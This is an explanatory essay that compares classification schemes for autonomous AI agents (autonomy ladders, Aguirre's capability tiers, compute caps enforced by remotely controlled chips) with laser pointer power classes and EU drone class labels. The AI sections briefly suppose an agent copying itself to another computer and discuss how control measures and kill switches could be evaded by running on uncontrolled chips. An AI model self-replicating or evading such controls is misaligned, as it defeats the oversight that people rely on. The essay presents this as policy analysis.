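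The levels would help courts decide who should have prevented an accident. Suppose a company's agent orders 400 office chairs instead of 40. If a manager had to approve the order, as at the lower levels, the company should bear most of the loss, because the manager could have caught the mistake. If the agent chose the supplier and paid without asking anyone, as at level 5, the developer should bear more of it. Interface borrowed this principle from British law on self-driving cars. "Developer" here includes both the company that trained the AI model and the one that built the software connecting it to websites and other tools. Courts would often hold the two jointly responsible, since an outsider can seldom tell which caused the fault.

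Interface's brief is unclear about who is responsible at level 3. Its summary says responsibility starts to move towards developers at that level, but the main text keeps it with users up to and including level 3. The brief suggests that strict liability may be appropriate at level 5. At level 4, this depends on whether built-in checks, such as a limit on the sites an agent can visit or a sign-off for payments, reduce the risk enough.

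These rules would give developers a reason to add such checks and sell agents at level 3 or 4. Agents might then cluster below level 5, which is what Interface wants. Any gain in safety depends on the checks. An "Approve all 212 actions?" box lowers an agent's rated level, but most people will click it without reading the list.

Interface acknowledges that shifting liability to developers also creates a moral hazard, because users of level 5 agents might deploy them carelessly if they never had to pay. It argues that neither side should be fully exempt from liability, and that users must still take care in choosing and overseeing an agent. This seems right, but it means that the level alone cannot settle a case. The law firm Jones Walker likewise expects that autonomy alone will not determine liability, and that courts will look at what authority the agent had, what safeguards were in place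 and how it was configured.

Interface chose autonomy because ability alone does not determine how much harm a system will do. A highly capable model that only answers questions leaves a person to act on the answers. Rules based on use are also awkward to apply to an agent that both books flights and screens job applicants. Interface acknowledges in its brief that the comparison with cars is imperfect, since cars operate in a more limited setting. It also notes that the British rules were untested when the brief came out, and that agents have no equivalent of the official authorisation those rules require for self-driving cars.

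### Aguirre's tiers

Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants to stop companies from building AI that humans cannot control. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that the greatest danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but can do only one thing, and the protein-folding program AlphaFold is brilliant but narrow and passive. His tiers therefore count how many of the three properties a system has in a strong form:

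| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | weak in all three | nothing | nothing |
| RT-1 | strong in one | nothing | depends on risk and use, possibly an approved safety case |
| RT-2 | strong in two | registration with a national authority | a safety case that bounds the risk of major harm, and independent audits, with national approval |
| RT-3 | strong in all three | official approval of a safety and security plan | a safety case that guarantees bounded risk, plus required features |
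| RT-4 | over either compute cap | banned | banned |

A safety case is a developer's documented argument that a system is safe enough. The required features at RT-3 include cybersecurity, controllability, alignment with human values, robustness to malicious use and a kill switch that nobody can remove. The ban at RT-4 would last until countries agreed to lift the cap.

Aguirre defines the three properties with examples. Autonomy is strong if a system performs complex, multi-step tasks with little human oversight, or "can easily be made to". Self-driving cars and trading bots qualify, but GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023, does not. Generality is strong if a system has a wide scope, does tasks it was not specifically trained for and can learn new ones, as GPT-4 can. Intelligence is strong if a system matches human experts at the tasks it does best, and a general model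 must do so across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold and OpenAI's o3 meet this standard, but GPT-4 and Siri do not.

The three properties are not equally dangerous, but ranking systems by how many they have treats them as if they were. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. An inspector would therefore need a list of exceptions.

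He would also reward developers for avoiding the combination. Anyone who builds or operates a system with all three properties would face strict, joint and several liability, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that the system was weak, narrow, passive or guaranteed to be safe, or that it used at most a tenth of the computing power the caps allow.

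### Compute caps and controls in the chips

The caps are the only numerical thresholds in Aguirre's tiers. They start at 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running a model. By his rough conversion, the second cap equals the speed of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A cluster running at that speed would reach the training cap in 10⁷ seconds, or about four months.

He counts training compute strictly. If a company uses 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train a large model, then 10²⁵ more to train a small one on the large one's answers, the small model's total is 5.1 × 10²⁶, because its abilities come partly from the large one. This rule prevents an easy way of evading the cap.

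Aguirre would enforce the caps through the chips themselves. Each chip would hold a secret cryptographic key, which would let a "governor", by default the company that sold it, control it from a distance. The governor could:

- license a fixed amount of computing, after which the chip needs new permission to continue
- allow the chip to connect only to approved chips, which limits the size of a cluster
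- limit the speed at which a model runs
- locate the chip by timing its replies to signed messages
- verify what code, data and amount of computing went into a model

Under his plan for the United States, any cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second would need regular permission from a remote governor. If the governor withheld it, the models on those chips would stop. The plan specifies who can use this off switch and how, which makes it much more definite than the European Parliament's. It would not stop a copy running on chips without the controls, so its effectiveness depends on how many such chips exist.

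Aguirre acknowledges that compute is a proxy for ability, which is itself a proxy for risk. He cites a study that found the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for the most capable models, then after five years a developer could match today's 10²⁷ FLOP model with about 10²⁵ FLOP. The proposed international agency could lower the cap, but it would have to keep lowering it, and the cap would apply to smaller and smaller companies.

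### One agent on three ladders

*Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability, describes OpenClaw as a personal agent in use that year. OpenClaw starts itself on a schedule, remembers earlier sessions, and sends messages for its owner through services such as WhatsApp and Slack. A small business owner could give it access to the web and a strong language model, and ask it to deal with her clients.

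OpenClaw is at least at level B on Kahana's ladder because it uses external data. Level C requires "minimal human intervention (human-in-the-loop)", but a human in the loop usually approves an action before it happens. An owner who approves every message is intervening more than minimally, and if she lets OpenClaw answer clients while she sleeps, she is not in the loop. Kahana's 2012 wording works better here, since OpenClaw plainly makes decisions on its own.

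OpenClaw arguably has two of the five features of level D, since it keeps working for weeks and imitates a human whenever it writes in its owner's name. It takes notes for its next session, but that is hardly recursive self-improvement. If the owner lets it run commands on her computer, it might be able to copy itself to another computer, which may or may not count as self-replication. Whether it exceeds human intelligence depends on how intelligence is measured. OpenClaw stays at level C if a system needs all five features to reach level D, but if two are enough, it is at level D and must have a permit.

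On Interface's ladder, OpenClaw is at level 5 if it has a broad goal, access to the open web and nobody checking its work. If its owner requires it to ask before sending a message or spending money, it drops to level 4 or perhaps lower. The owner can change that setting at any time. If she turns the approvals off and OpenClaw promises a client a 90% discount, the developer's share of the responsibility grows because of the owner's choice.

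OpenClaw has strong autonomy even while the approvals are on, because the owner can turn them off and Aguirre counts what a system "can easily be made to" do. It also has strong generality if its underlying model is general. Aguirre rates GPT-4's intelligence as weak, so OpenClaw would be in RT-2 if it ran on GPT-4. It would be in RT-3 and need a kill switch if it ran on o3, whose intelligence he rates as strong.

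| Ladder | Lower result | Higher result | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahana | C | D | whether a system needs all the features of level D |
| Interface | 4 | 5 | whether the owner requires approvals |
| Aguirre | RT-2 | RT-3 | whether the model matches human experts |

RT-3 differs from what Aguirre calls "full" AGI, which must match top experts at essentially all cognitive tasks. OpenClaw with o3 would fall well short of that standard. His rules for the most dangerous combination would therefore cover quite ordinary assistants, unless developers could prove those assistants were controllable.

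### Is the model or the product being classed?

OpenClaw's class on Aguirre's ladder changes when its owner swaps one model for another, even though the agent program stays the same. Adding code around a model can also change the class. A model that only answers questions has little autonomy, but a few hundred lines of code that let it act on its answers can give it a great deal.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from an agent's capability. They grade it by the user's role, which is operator at the lowest level, then collaborator, consultant, approver and, at the highest, observer. A developer could sell the same model in one product that asks before each step and another that only lets the user watch. Feng and colleagues suggest autonomy certificates for agents, which would have to apply to the product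 because the same model can be sold at different levels of autonomy.

Kahana also classed the product, which he called an app. Interface groups the makers of the model and the product together, which helps a victim but does not specify what each company must do. Aguirre's tiers are harder to apply because they attach duties to training, and a company cannot seek approval before training for an agent that somebody else will build on its model two years later. The phrase "can easily be made to" suggests that he would class a model by the most autonomous product it could support. But he lists GPT-4 as lacking strong autonomy, even though people had already built agents on it.

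Aguirre admits that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. If so, only two of his three properties, generality and capability, would distinguish the strongest models, because anyone could add autonomy. It would be more practical to class the model by ability and the product by autonomy, and to make each company responsible for the part it controls. A product's class would then have to change with its model and settings, so a printed label would not be enough.

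### Whether an inspector could apply the words

Interface concedes that making its levels measurable is a key challenge and that realistic tests of autonomy are an open research problem. It also leaves open how to define when a user is "in charge" of an agent, although the whole division of liability depends on that definition. Such scales are being adopted despite these problems. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for companies to rate the risk of agents they build themselves, uses the five levels from Feng and colleagues and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

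Some of the wording can be made easier to check. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) adapts the levels of driving automation to a company's information systems and gives each level a verifiable criterion. At level 2, for example, the system may only recommend actions from a fixed catalogue, and a human decides whether to carry them out. The system logs every recommendation, so an inspector can read both the catalogue and the log. The higher levels are less clear-cut because somebody still has to grade the "criticality" of each action. A level 3 system may carry out actions of low or moderate criticality without continuous supervision, while a level 4 system may also carry out highly critical ones.

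An inspector could also read the agent's code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) tried this on a selection of applications, using criteria based on AutoGen, a framework for building agents. An inspector can tell from the code whether a program stops to ask for permission, but not whether the person who gives permission has read the request.

Kahana suggested in 2019 that assessors could score systems within a level, giving more points for greater autonomy, much as security specialists score software flaws. Two level D systems could then carry different liability. Scoring would make the levels less crude, but assessors would first have to know that both systems belonged at level D.

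Aguirre has the best reply. He wants crisp definitions for whatever the law bans, which is why RT-4 depends on numbers. He accepts that the tiers below it will have many grey areas that need strong institutions. Companies, charities and government agencies would write detailed standards for terms such as "weak" and "passive". A developer that wanted lighter liability would have to make the case that its system met these standards, and an agency or accredited auditor would have to approve it. The inspector would check the developer's case rather than work out the class from scratch, and doubtful cases would stay under the stricter rules. However, a developer claiming that an agent is passive would have to show that nobody could easily make it act alone, and a customer might be able to do that within an afternoon.

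## Laser classes: labels, locks and measured compliance

An inspector can class a laser by measuring the power of its beam in milliwatts (thousandths of a watt) and looking up the class in a table, without having to decide what "minimal human intervention" means. The United States has required manufacturers to class lasers this way since August 1976. They must also print the class on all but the weakest products and build locks and warning lights into the more powerful ones. Even so, when government scientists measured 122 laser pointers, about three-quarters of the pointers did not comply with the rules.

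### How the beam sets the class

*Laser products*, the US rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, has six classes. A product's class depends on its accessible emission, the laser radiation that could reach any part of a human body while the product is in use. A laser printer is usually in Class I, the lowest, because its casing keeps the beam inside. If someone can take the laser out and run it without altering it, the laser counts as a separate product and needs its own class.

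The maker must test for the worst case by turning every control to the setting that gives the most radiation, moving the detector to wherever the reading is highest, and including start-up and shut-down. The maker must also allow for measurement errors and for any increase in output as the laser ages. If people are unlikely to view the beam through binoculars or similar instruments, the meter collects light through an opening 7 millimetres wide, roughly the width of a pupil in the dark. Otherwise the opening is 50 millimetres wide, because such instruments gather more of the beam into the eye.

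The limits vary with the colour of the light and the length of the exposure, but for a steady visible beam they are fairly simple:

| US class | Nearest international class | Steady visible beam | Warning on the label | Typical product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1, 1M | lowest limit, under 1 mW | none | laser printer |
| IIa | 2, 2M | above Class I, under 1 mW | "Avoid Long-Term Viewing of Direct Laser Radiation" | bar code scanner |
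| II | 2, 2M | up to 1 mW | "Do not stare into beam" | bar code scanner |
| IIIa | 3R | 1 to 5 mW | "Avoid direct eye exposure" (a milder warning for wide beams) | laser pointer |
| IIIb | 3B | 5 to 500 mW | "Avoid direct exposure to beam" | research laser |
| IV | 4 | over 500 mW | "Avoid eye or skin exposure to direct or scattered radiation" | industrial laser |

The international classes come from the standard IEC 60825-1, which also classifies lasers by accessible emission. *Retinal burns from laser pointers*, a medical article about injured children, lists eight classes in the British version. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the American rule, gives rough equivalents between the two systems in *Laser Products and Instruments*. The letter M marks beams that are more dangerous when viewed through binoculars or a telescope. FDA guidance lets makers follow the international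 standard's classes, tests and built-in controls instead of the American ones, so a pointer in an American shop may be labeled either IIIa or 3R.

The 1-milliwatt limit reflects people's tendency to blink at bright light. According to Australia's radiation safety agency, ARPANSA, blinking can protect the eye from a beam of up to 1 milliwatt but is less effective against stronger ones. Power is therefore a much better proxy for danger than weight was for the delivery robots, but it is still imperfect. A weak laser can injure someone who stares at it for long enough, and people do not blink at infrared light because they cannot see it.

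### Locks, lamps and shutters

The higher classes need more built-in controls:

| Control | How it works | US classes that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Protective housing, with safety interlocks where needed | encloses the beam wherever people do not need access to it, and blocks it if someone opens a cover that would expose them | all |
| Emission indicator | gives a light or sound while the laser is emitting; in IIIb and IV the signal must start before the beam | II, IIIa, IIIb, IV |
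| Beam attenuator | a permanently attached shutter, or something similar, that blocks the beam without switching the laser off | II, IIIa, IIIb, IV |
| Key switch | stops the laser from working once someone removes the key | IIIb, IV |
| Remote interlock connector | lets a laboratory wire the laser to a door switch, so that opening the door cuts the beam | IIIb, IV |
| Manual reset | keeps the laser off after a remote interlock or a power cut of more than five seconds, until a person restarts it | IV |

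Each of these simple devices deals with a specific accident, such as a technician walking into the room during an experiment or the power returning while someone is leaning over the equipment.

The rule also bars makers from exposing people to a higher class of radiation than the product needs to do its job. Pointers and other lasers for demonstration or entertainment may not exceed Class IIIa. The FDA's *Important Information for Laser Pointer Manufacturers* explains that a company may sell a battery-powered Class IIIb laser if it has the required controls and paperwork, but may not promote it for pointing or amusement. A company could therefore legally advertise a 50-milliwatt laser as laboratory equipment but not as a pointer.

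### A 5-milliwatt label on an 85-milliwatt beam

In January 2020, doctors at Oslo University Hospital examined a group of teenage boys who had been playing with a green handheld laser bought online. The laser was labeled "Class III", with a maximum output of less than 5 milliwatts. Faraj, Bathen and colleagues (2022), in *Retinal injuries in seven teenage boys from the same handheld laser*, report that the boys had easily removed a lens that split the beam into a pattern. When physicists at the university also removed it, they measured 80 to 90 milliwatts.

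The laser's measured output was 85 milliwatts, above the 5-milliwatt limit of Class IIIa and well below the 500-milliwatt limit of Class IIIb, so it belonged in IIIb, or 3B in the international system. The "Class III" label did not show this, because in American law that term covers both IIIa and IIIb, and a label has to specify which applies. A compliant version for the American market would have needed a warning to avoid direct exposure, a key switch, a remote interlock connector, an indicator that comes on before the beam, and an attenuator, and it could not have been sold as a pointer.

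Blinking would not have helped much. If a person takes a quarter of a second to blink, a 1-milliwatt beam delivers 0.25 millijoules to the eye in that time. An 85-milliwatt beam delivers that much in about 3 milliseconds, and 21 millijoules by the time the lid closes. The doctors found injuries in ten eyes. All seven boys recovered fairly sharp vision within a year, but three still had small blind spots.

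The Oslo laser had a safety key, but it made no difference because the boys had the key too. A key switch is useful in a laboratory, where a supervisor can keep the key, but it does little when the seller posts the key and the laser to a teenager together.

An American case shows why the rule requires testing at maximum output. A 17-year-old stared for 20 to 25 seconds at a red pointer that his father had bought online, also labelled as under 5 milliwatts. Dhrami-Gavazi, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Multimodal imaging documentation of rapid evolution of retinal changes*, measured 85 to 90 milliwatts with the original batteries and 102.5 to 105 with new ones. Fresh batteries raised the output by about a fifth, which could push a pointer just under the limit over it but cannot explain why this one exceeded its label by so much.

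It is hard to tell how common such injuries are. Faraj and colleagues cite a 2017 review that found 111 patients in 48 publications. The true number is higher because doctors do not publish every case, but nobody can work out a rate from published cases alone.

### The 2013 tests

In 2013, researchers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, reported the first precise measurements of a large number of handheld lasers. Earlier reports of dangerous green lasers in journals and the media had been anecdotal. Joshua Hadler, NIST's laser safety officer, built a test bench from a power meter, two filters that separate visible light from infrared, and holders that keep each pointer aligned. According to NIST (2013), its readings were accurate to within 5%, and anyone could build one from standard parts for about $2,000.

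For *Random testing reveals excessive power in commercial laser pointers* (2013), Hadler, Tobares and Dowell randomly selected 122 pointers labeled IIIa or 3R that sellers described as suitable for classrooms and other public places. The team bought most of them online, according to *Government agency finds most laser pointers they purchased are overpowered*, a page on the website LaserPointerSafety. The paper reports that 89.7% of the green pointers and 44.4% of the red ones exceeded the legal limit at one or more wavelengths. About half of all the pointers emitted at least twice the limit. The strongest produced 66.5 milliwatts, 13 times the legal limit for visible light.

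These figures do not give the share of all pointers that break the law. Shops that sell to schools may have better stock than online sellers, and a random choice of products counts a model that sells ten units as much as one that sells ten thousand. The overall compliance rate also depends on the mix of colours. Slate's *Your Laser Pointer Is Probably Illegal* (2013) reports that only 26% of the whole sample complied. If all the pointers were green or red, about two-thirds must have been green, and a sample with more red ones would have had a higher rate.

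A pointer could also fail by emitting too much infrared, even if its visible light stayed within 5 milliwatts. Infrared has a separate, lower limit, under 2 milliwatts for these pointers. The trade report *90% of green laser pointers flout safety regulations* (2013) notes that more than three-quarters of the green ones exceeded it. The 89.7% therefore counts failures on either limit, not just overpowered green beams. It is still a fair measure of how many green pointers could be dangerous, since infrared also burns the retina.

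### Why the labels were wrong

Part of the explanation is technical. A green pointer makes its light by converting infrared, and some of the infrared escapes unless a filter blocks it. *The dangerous dark companion of bright green lasers* reports a teardown of one pointer, which had no such filter. Inside Science's *Many Green Laser Pointers Pose Greater Hazards Than Labeled* (2013) reports that an inexpensive filter would solve the problem. A careless maker who measured only the green light, or nothing at all, could leave the filter out and still believe the label.

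But a missing infrared filter does not explain a red pointer at 100 milliwatts, where incentives probably matter more. A maker who admits that a laser is in Class IIIb has to add the key, the connector and the other controls, and then cannot sell it as a pointer. Printing "<5 mW" avoids all of that. The makers in the robot example changed the product to get under the threshold, by using a lighter frame, while a dishonest laser maker only has to change the label.

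Buyers are unlikely to notice a mislabeled laser because, as Faraj and colleagues point out, weak and strong handheld lasers can look the same. A shop would have to sell 200 pointers at $10 each to bring in the price of Hadler's test bench. Hadler told Slate that twenty years earlier, producing this kind of green beam took a $30,000 laboratory instrument. Hardly anyone checks the power of a $10 pointer, though the buyer of such an instrument could reasonably have done so.

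### What the FDA can do

The maker classes the laser, tests it, certifies that it complies, and reports to the FDA. The rule does not require an outside laboratory to confirm the result. A company that later modifies a certified laser in a way that affects the requirements is legally treated as a manufacturer and must certify the laser again. Recertification is a workable answer to the problem Karnow had with changing software, because a laser seldom changes by itself and a new measurement determines its class.

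The FDA can make a manufacturer repair, replace or refund illegal lasers, and customs officers can detain and seize imports. A standing order, Import Alert 95-04, lets officials hold certain lasers at the border without examining them. An older FDA text of the alert lists three grounds: the product fails the standard, it lacks certification, or nobody has filed a report on it. The alert was still on the FDA's list in September 2026. The importer can submit evidence that the goods comply, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, but the goods cannot enter the country if that evidence is inadequate.

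This arrangement saves officials a lot of measuring, since they can check for a missing report without a power meter. It should work well against an importer that brings in pallets of pointers under its own name, but less well against an overseas seller who mails one pointer at a time and can reopen online under another name. The FDA also advises consumers to check the label for the manufacturer's name, the date of manufacture, a warning, the class and a statement of compliance. This helps them avoid products with no proper label, but a dishonest maker can print all five items.

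### Australia's stricter limit

Countries that use nearly the same laser classes disagree about which ones the public should be able to buy. The World Health Organization advised in 1998 that pointers above Class 2 were too powerful for general use, and Public Health England gave similar advice in 2014. Both would limit pointers to 1 milliwatt, while the United States allows 5.

Australia set a legal limit of 1 milliwatt for laser pointers after people shone green lasers at aircraft near Sydney airport in coordinated incidents in March 2008. The Australian Customs and Border Protection Service's *Post Implementation Review* (2012) explains that the government took the limit from the state of Victoria, which already banned possession of stronger pointers. From July 2008, anyone importing a pointer above the limit needed permission from the police and then from customs, which took at least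 three weeks. Surveyors and astronomers could apply, although customs usually refused astronomers who wanted more than 20 milliwatts. In New South Wales, possessing such a pointer without a permit can now lead to 14 years in prison, according to the legal website Mondaq.

In 2012 Trevor Wheatley, who chaired Australia's committee on laser safety standards, tried to buy legal laser pointers. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Worrying Failure Of Australia's Ban On High-Power Laser Pointers* (2014), he searched shopping websites for "laser pointer 1 mW" and ordered 44, 27 of them from abroad. Customs intercepted three, kept two that were over the limit and sent the third on. Another never arrived. Of the 41 he received, 39 exceeded 1 milliwatt, and one red pointer produced 112 milliwatts. Only the most expensive, at more than AU$80, performed as claimed and met the safety standards.

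Sellers had advertised all of Wheatley's pointers as 1 milliwatt or less, yet 11 arrived labelled under 5 milliwatts and one under 10. Wheatley concluded that foreign suppliers were aiming at the 5-milliwatt limit used elsewhere and advertising the same goods to Australians as 1 milliwatt. His other figures fit that explanation. The website LaserPointerSafety reports in *Ban on laser pointers has been a "detriment" to safety* that 78% of his pointers emitted between 5 and 100 milliwatts. Including the 112-milliwatt one, about 80% would have been too strong even for the United States, close to the 74% of Hadler's sample that failed. The comparison is rough because the samples differ in colour and in how the researchers chose them, and Hadler also failed pointers for infrared. But it gives no sign that the stricter Australian limit led to weaker pointers.

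Laser pointers did no better in a later test at RMIT University in Melbourne. Researchers bought pointers for less than AU$30 each, and all four green models emitted between 51 and 127 times the Australian limit (Medical Xpress, 2016). Four models are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that dangerous pointers were still easy to buy eight years after the restriction began.

### Did the restrictions reduce harm?

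Reports of lasers aimed at aircraft in Australia rose 28%, from 648 in 2007–08 to 828 in 2010–11. This does not prove that the import control failed, because lasers were getting cheaper and publicity may have encouraged pilots to report incidents and other people to copy them. Wheatley accepted that the law had probably discouraged some buyers. His main objection was that it had not made strong pointers noticeably harder to get, and that a strong laser with a "safe" label is worse than one with an accurate label. His point about labels seems right for eye injuries, since a parent may hand a child a strong pointer marked 1 milliwatt. It matters less for aircraft, because someone who aims a laser at a cockpit is unlikely to care about the label.

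Australian customs had bought power meters and made a training film for its regional officers, so it could measure the pointers it found. Wheatley estimated that up to half a million might have entered the country in 2012. If an officer needs five minutes to unpack, test and repack each one, testing that many would take about 42,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for some 25 people. A government could afford that, but finding the pointers is harder. Many of Wheatley's foreign packages gave no indication of their contents, so officers would have had to open a lot of other post to find them.

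New Zealand introduced controls on importing, supplying and acquiring high-power laser pointers, including a 2019 customs order, according to its Ministry of Health. Norway's radiation authority has proposed a ban across Europe. Other measures punish misuse. A 2012 US law made aiming a laser at an aircraft a federal crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, and British police have used infrared cameras to find people who point lasers into the sky. These measures do not depend on the label, but they do not protect a child who stares into a beam at home.

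Wheatley suggested involving the manufacturers and the websites that sell pointers. In 2022 ARPANSA and eBay Australia jointly reminded businesses and consumers of the risks, but a dishonest seller can ignore a reminder. A shopping website could do more by buying one pointer from each seller and measuring it, as Wheatley did. It would not need NIST's accuracy, since even a meter that read half the true power would have exposed the Oslo laser.

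## Drone class labels with identification and airspace software built in

Product labels can't be read from a distance. The European Union's rules for small drones partly solve this problem by requiring most classes to broadcast their identity and position during flight. Three of the classes must also carry software that warns the pilot about restricted airspace. The EU took nearly five years to bring its class labels fully into use. The United States requires the broadcast but has no comparable labels. A study there found that barely half of registered commercial drones were broadcasting.

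### What separates C0 from C6

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945* (2019) sorts drones into seven classes. These were the main requirements in May 2025:

| Class | Take-off mass, with payload | Speed | Remote identification | Geo-awareness | Outside check before sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | under 250 g | up to 19 m/s | no | no | no |
| C1 | under 900 g, or under 80 joules to a person's head | up to 19 m/s | yes | yes | yes |
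| C2 | under 4 kg | no maximum, but a slow mode of 3 m/s | yes | yes | yes |
| C3 | under 25 kg | no maximum | yes | yes | yes |
| C4 | under 25 kg | no maximum | no | no | no |
| C5 | under 25 kg | no maximum, but a slow mode of 5 m/s | yes | optional | no |
| C6 | under 25 kg | up to 50 m/s | yes | optional | no |

There are a few exceptions. For example, tethered drones in classes C3, C5 and C6 do not have to broadcast. Makers of C0, C4, C5 and C6 drones can avoid the outside check only if they follow the official standards.

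Direct remote identification is a radio broadcast that an ordinary phone nearby can receive. It includes the operator's registration number, the drone's serial number, position, height, course and speed, and the position of the pilot or the take-off point. The broadcast does not have to include the drone's class, but an authority could ask the maker for it using the serial number.

Geo-awareness software compares the drone's position with a map of restricted zones and alerts the pilot to a likely breach. It does not have to stop the drone, but a maker may add a function that does, if it does not make the flight less safe and the pilot can see when it is active. The maps come from national governments, so the software is of little use in a country that has not published any.

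A C4 drone can weigh as much as a C3 drone but needs neither the identification nor the airspace software. The class suits traditional model aircraft, and the regulation bars automatic flight modes except for help with stability and a fixed response to a lost signal. The line between C3 and C4 therefore depends partly on autonomy, which is hard to grade in AI agents. It is easier to grade here because an inspector can try to make the aircraft follow a route by itself.

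*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1058* (2020) added classes C5 and C6 for riskier flights that the operator declares to an authority. Drones in both classes must have a kill switch that lets the pilot end the flight. It must work independently of the automatic controls, force the drone down and stop it from flying sideways under power. This requirement is far more precise than the European Parliament's request for kill switches on robots. A C6 drone must also be able to stay inside a volume of air that the operator has programmed.

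A maker can sell a C6 drone without an outside check but not a C1 drone, which seems odd. The maker must, however, tell the market surveillance authority when it puts a C5 or C6 drone on sale, so officials at least know the product exists.

### One drone from design to flight

To carry a C1 label, an 800-gram camera drone must stay under 900 grams with its payload, fly no faster than 19 metres per second and make no more than 81 decibels of noise. It also needs a built-in height limit of 120 metres, which its designers may let the pilot change, and a green flashing light for night flights. If the drone loses contact with the controller, it must recover the link or end the flight in a way that reduces the danger to others.

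A drone over the weight limit can still qualify for C1 if it would transmit less than 80 joules to a person's head after falling at its terminal velocity. Suppose a 1.1-kilogram drone falls at 15 metres per second. It carries about 124 joules, but if its frame crumples on impact, perhaps only 70 of them reach the head. Makers can therefore either meet the weight limit, which is simple to check, or use the more accurate impact test. The imaginary city with its delivery robots did not offer that choice. The weight limit still allows some drones that could hit hard. A rigid 890-gram drone falling at the same speed carries 100 joules, and its maker does not have to test how much of that would reach a person's head.

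The maker must then use a notified body, an independent assessor under EU product law. The body either reads the technical file, tests sample drones and issues a certificate if the design passes, or approves and monitors the maker's whole quality system. The maker signs a declaration that states the class, adds the CE marking, and puts a class label at least 5 millimetres high on the drone and its packaging. The shop must check that the drone comes with the required markings and documents.

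Makers may update the software of a drone they have already sold only if the drone still complies, so an update that raised this drone's top speed to 22 metres per second would be illegal. If a notified body has certified the design, the maker must also report any change that might affect compliance and get additional approval. This rule deals with changing software better than Karnow's tags did, because it applies to the machine's properties as well as its identity. Speed and height are also easy to measure again after an update, which helps.

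The buyer registers as an operator and enters the registration number into the drone, which checks the number and reports an error if it is wrong. According to EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, the class label determines which subcategory of the "open" category the pilot may fly in. The open category covers low-risk flights that need no prior permission. A C1 drone can fly in subcategory A1, which allows flights near people.

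The label affects where an owner can fly. According to the training company DroneLicense.eu, a drone bought in 2023 without a label has to fly in subcategory A3, at least 150 metres from residential areas, even if it is otherwise identical to a labelled one. Its owner may have to drive out of town, while the owner of the labelled drone can use a local park if no other restriction applies.

### Labels that came before the standards

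The first drone on the market with a C1 label did not meet the requirements. DroneXL's *Holy Stone drone with ‘C1 label’ doesn’t meet EU product requirements* (2022) reports that the HS720E had no remote identification and no geofencing (software that keeps a drone out of an area or warns its pilot). Technical specifications for these functions did not exist yet, so no maker could have earned the label. As with the mislabelled laser pointers, the seller had printed a class that made the product more useful to customers. Unlike with the laser pointers, a buyer could spot the problem without a power meter, by reading the list of features.

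In early 2022, EASA warned buyers in *FAQ n.135901* that a label did not guarantee compliance. Drones in C1, C2 and C3 could not comply until at least March because the procedures for demonstrating their conformity were missing. The supporting standards would not be ready before the end of the year, which also made compliance difficult for the other classes. National authorities were responsible for checking the labels, but EASA advised buyers to take their own precautions and recommended "great caution" when buying a labelled drone.

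The original deadline had become unrealistic, so the Commission extended the transition by a year. New drones then needed labels from 1 January 2024, according to the Finnish transport agency Traficom's *Deadline for marking new drones as class C* (2022). By August 2022 makers were seeking labels. The Drone Girl's *EASA class identification label DJI Mavic 3 drone* (2022) covers the label for a camera drone from DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market. Makers would have had an easier time if the Commission had set the deadline only after the standards were ready, since they can't design products to meet standards that haven't been written.

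### Drones sold before the labels

By then people owned many drones that had no label. Interim rules let owners fly them until the end of 2023. For example, a drone under 500 grams could fly in the open category, but not over people. Since January 2024, an unlabelled drone can fly in subcategory A1 if it weighs less than 250 grams, or in A3 if it weighs less than 25 kilograms. EASA does not require owners to modify these drones or add a sticker.

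People who own older drones can keep them, but the heavier ones have to stay away from towns. This is a reasonable way to treat people who bought a legal product. The disadvantage is that older drones do not have to broadcast identification in the open category, so someone who sees one cannot use a phone to find out whose it is. The regulation does provide for identification add-ons that owners could attach to older drones.

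Some owners would prefer to get a label so they can fly closer to people. In the forum thread *UK Class Marks, Remote ID and drone regulation changes*, a contributor writes that owners of DJI's Mini 4K can apply to have it classed as C1 in the EU. Retroactive labels fit the regulation awkwardly, because it requires the maker to attach the label before the drone first goes on the market. They do no harm if an update adds the missing functions and a notified body has examined the updated design, but labeling a drone that lacks them would repeat the HS720E's problem.

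### Drones built at 249 grams

A drone under 250 grams can be in class C0, which requires no remote identification, geo-awareness or assessment by a notified body. Its owner can fly it in subcategory A1 even if it has no label. Makers therefore have a strong reason to keep drones under 250 grams, and DJI sells its Mini drones at just under that weight.

The limit includes the payload, so the owner can lose the advantage by adding accessories. A 249-gram drone with 20 grams of propeller guards weighs 269 grams and no longer qualifies for C0.

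Drones just under the weight limit are popular. DroneXL (2026) describes a US study that detected drone broadcasts using 166 sensors at 64 locations. DJI's Mini 4 Pro accounted for 19% of the drones detected, ahead of the heavier Air 3 at 13%. The American threshold is 0.55 pounds, or about 249.5 grams. The true share of very light drones may be higher, since many of them do not have to broadcast and the sensors would miss any that don't.

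This does not prove bunching, since people may buy small drones just because they fit in a pocket. A better test would count the models on sale in each ten-gram band on both sides of 250 grams and compare the counts with those from before the rules. But a designer is unlikely to arrive at 249 grams by accident, so the threshold must explain at least part of the pattern.

If the rule is meant to protect people on the ground, makers who keep their drones just under the weight limit are doing what a regulator would hope. At 19 metres per second, a 249-gram drone carries about 45 joules, compared with 144 for an 800-gram one. But weight has little bearing on whether a drone can film someone's bedroom or get in the way of an aircraft, and a 249-gram camera drone can do both without broadcasting anything.

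### Britain's lower threshold

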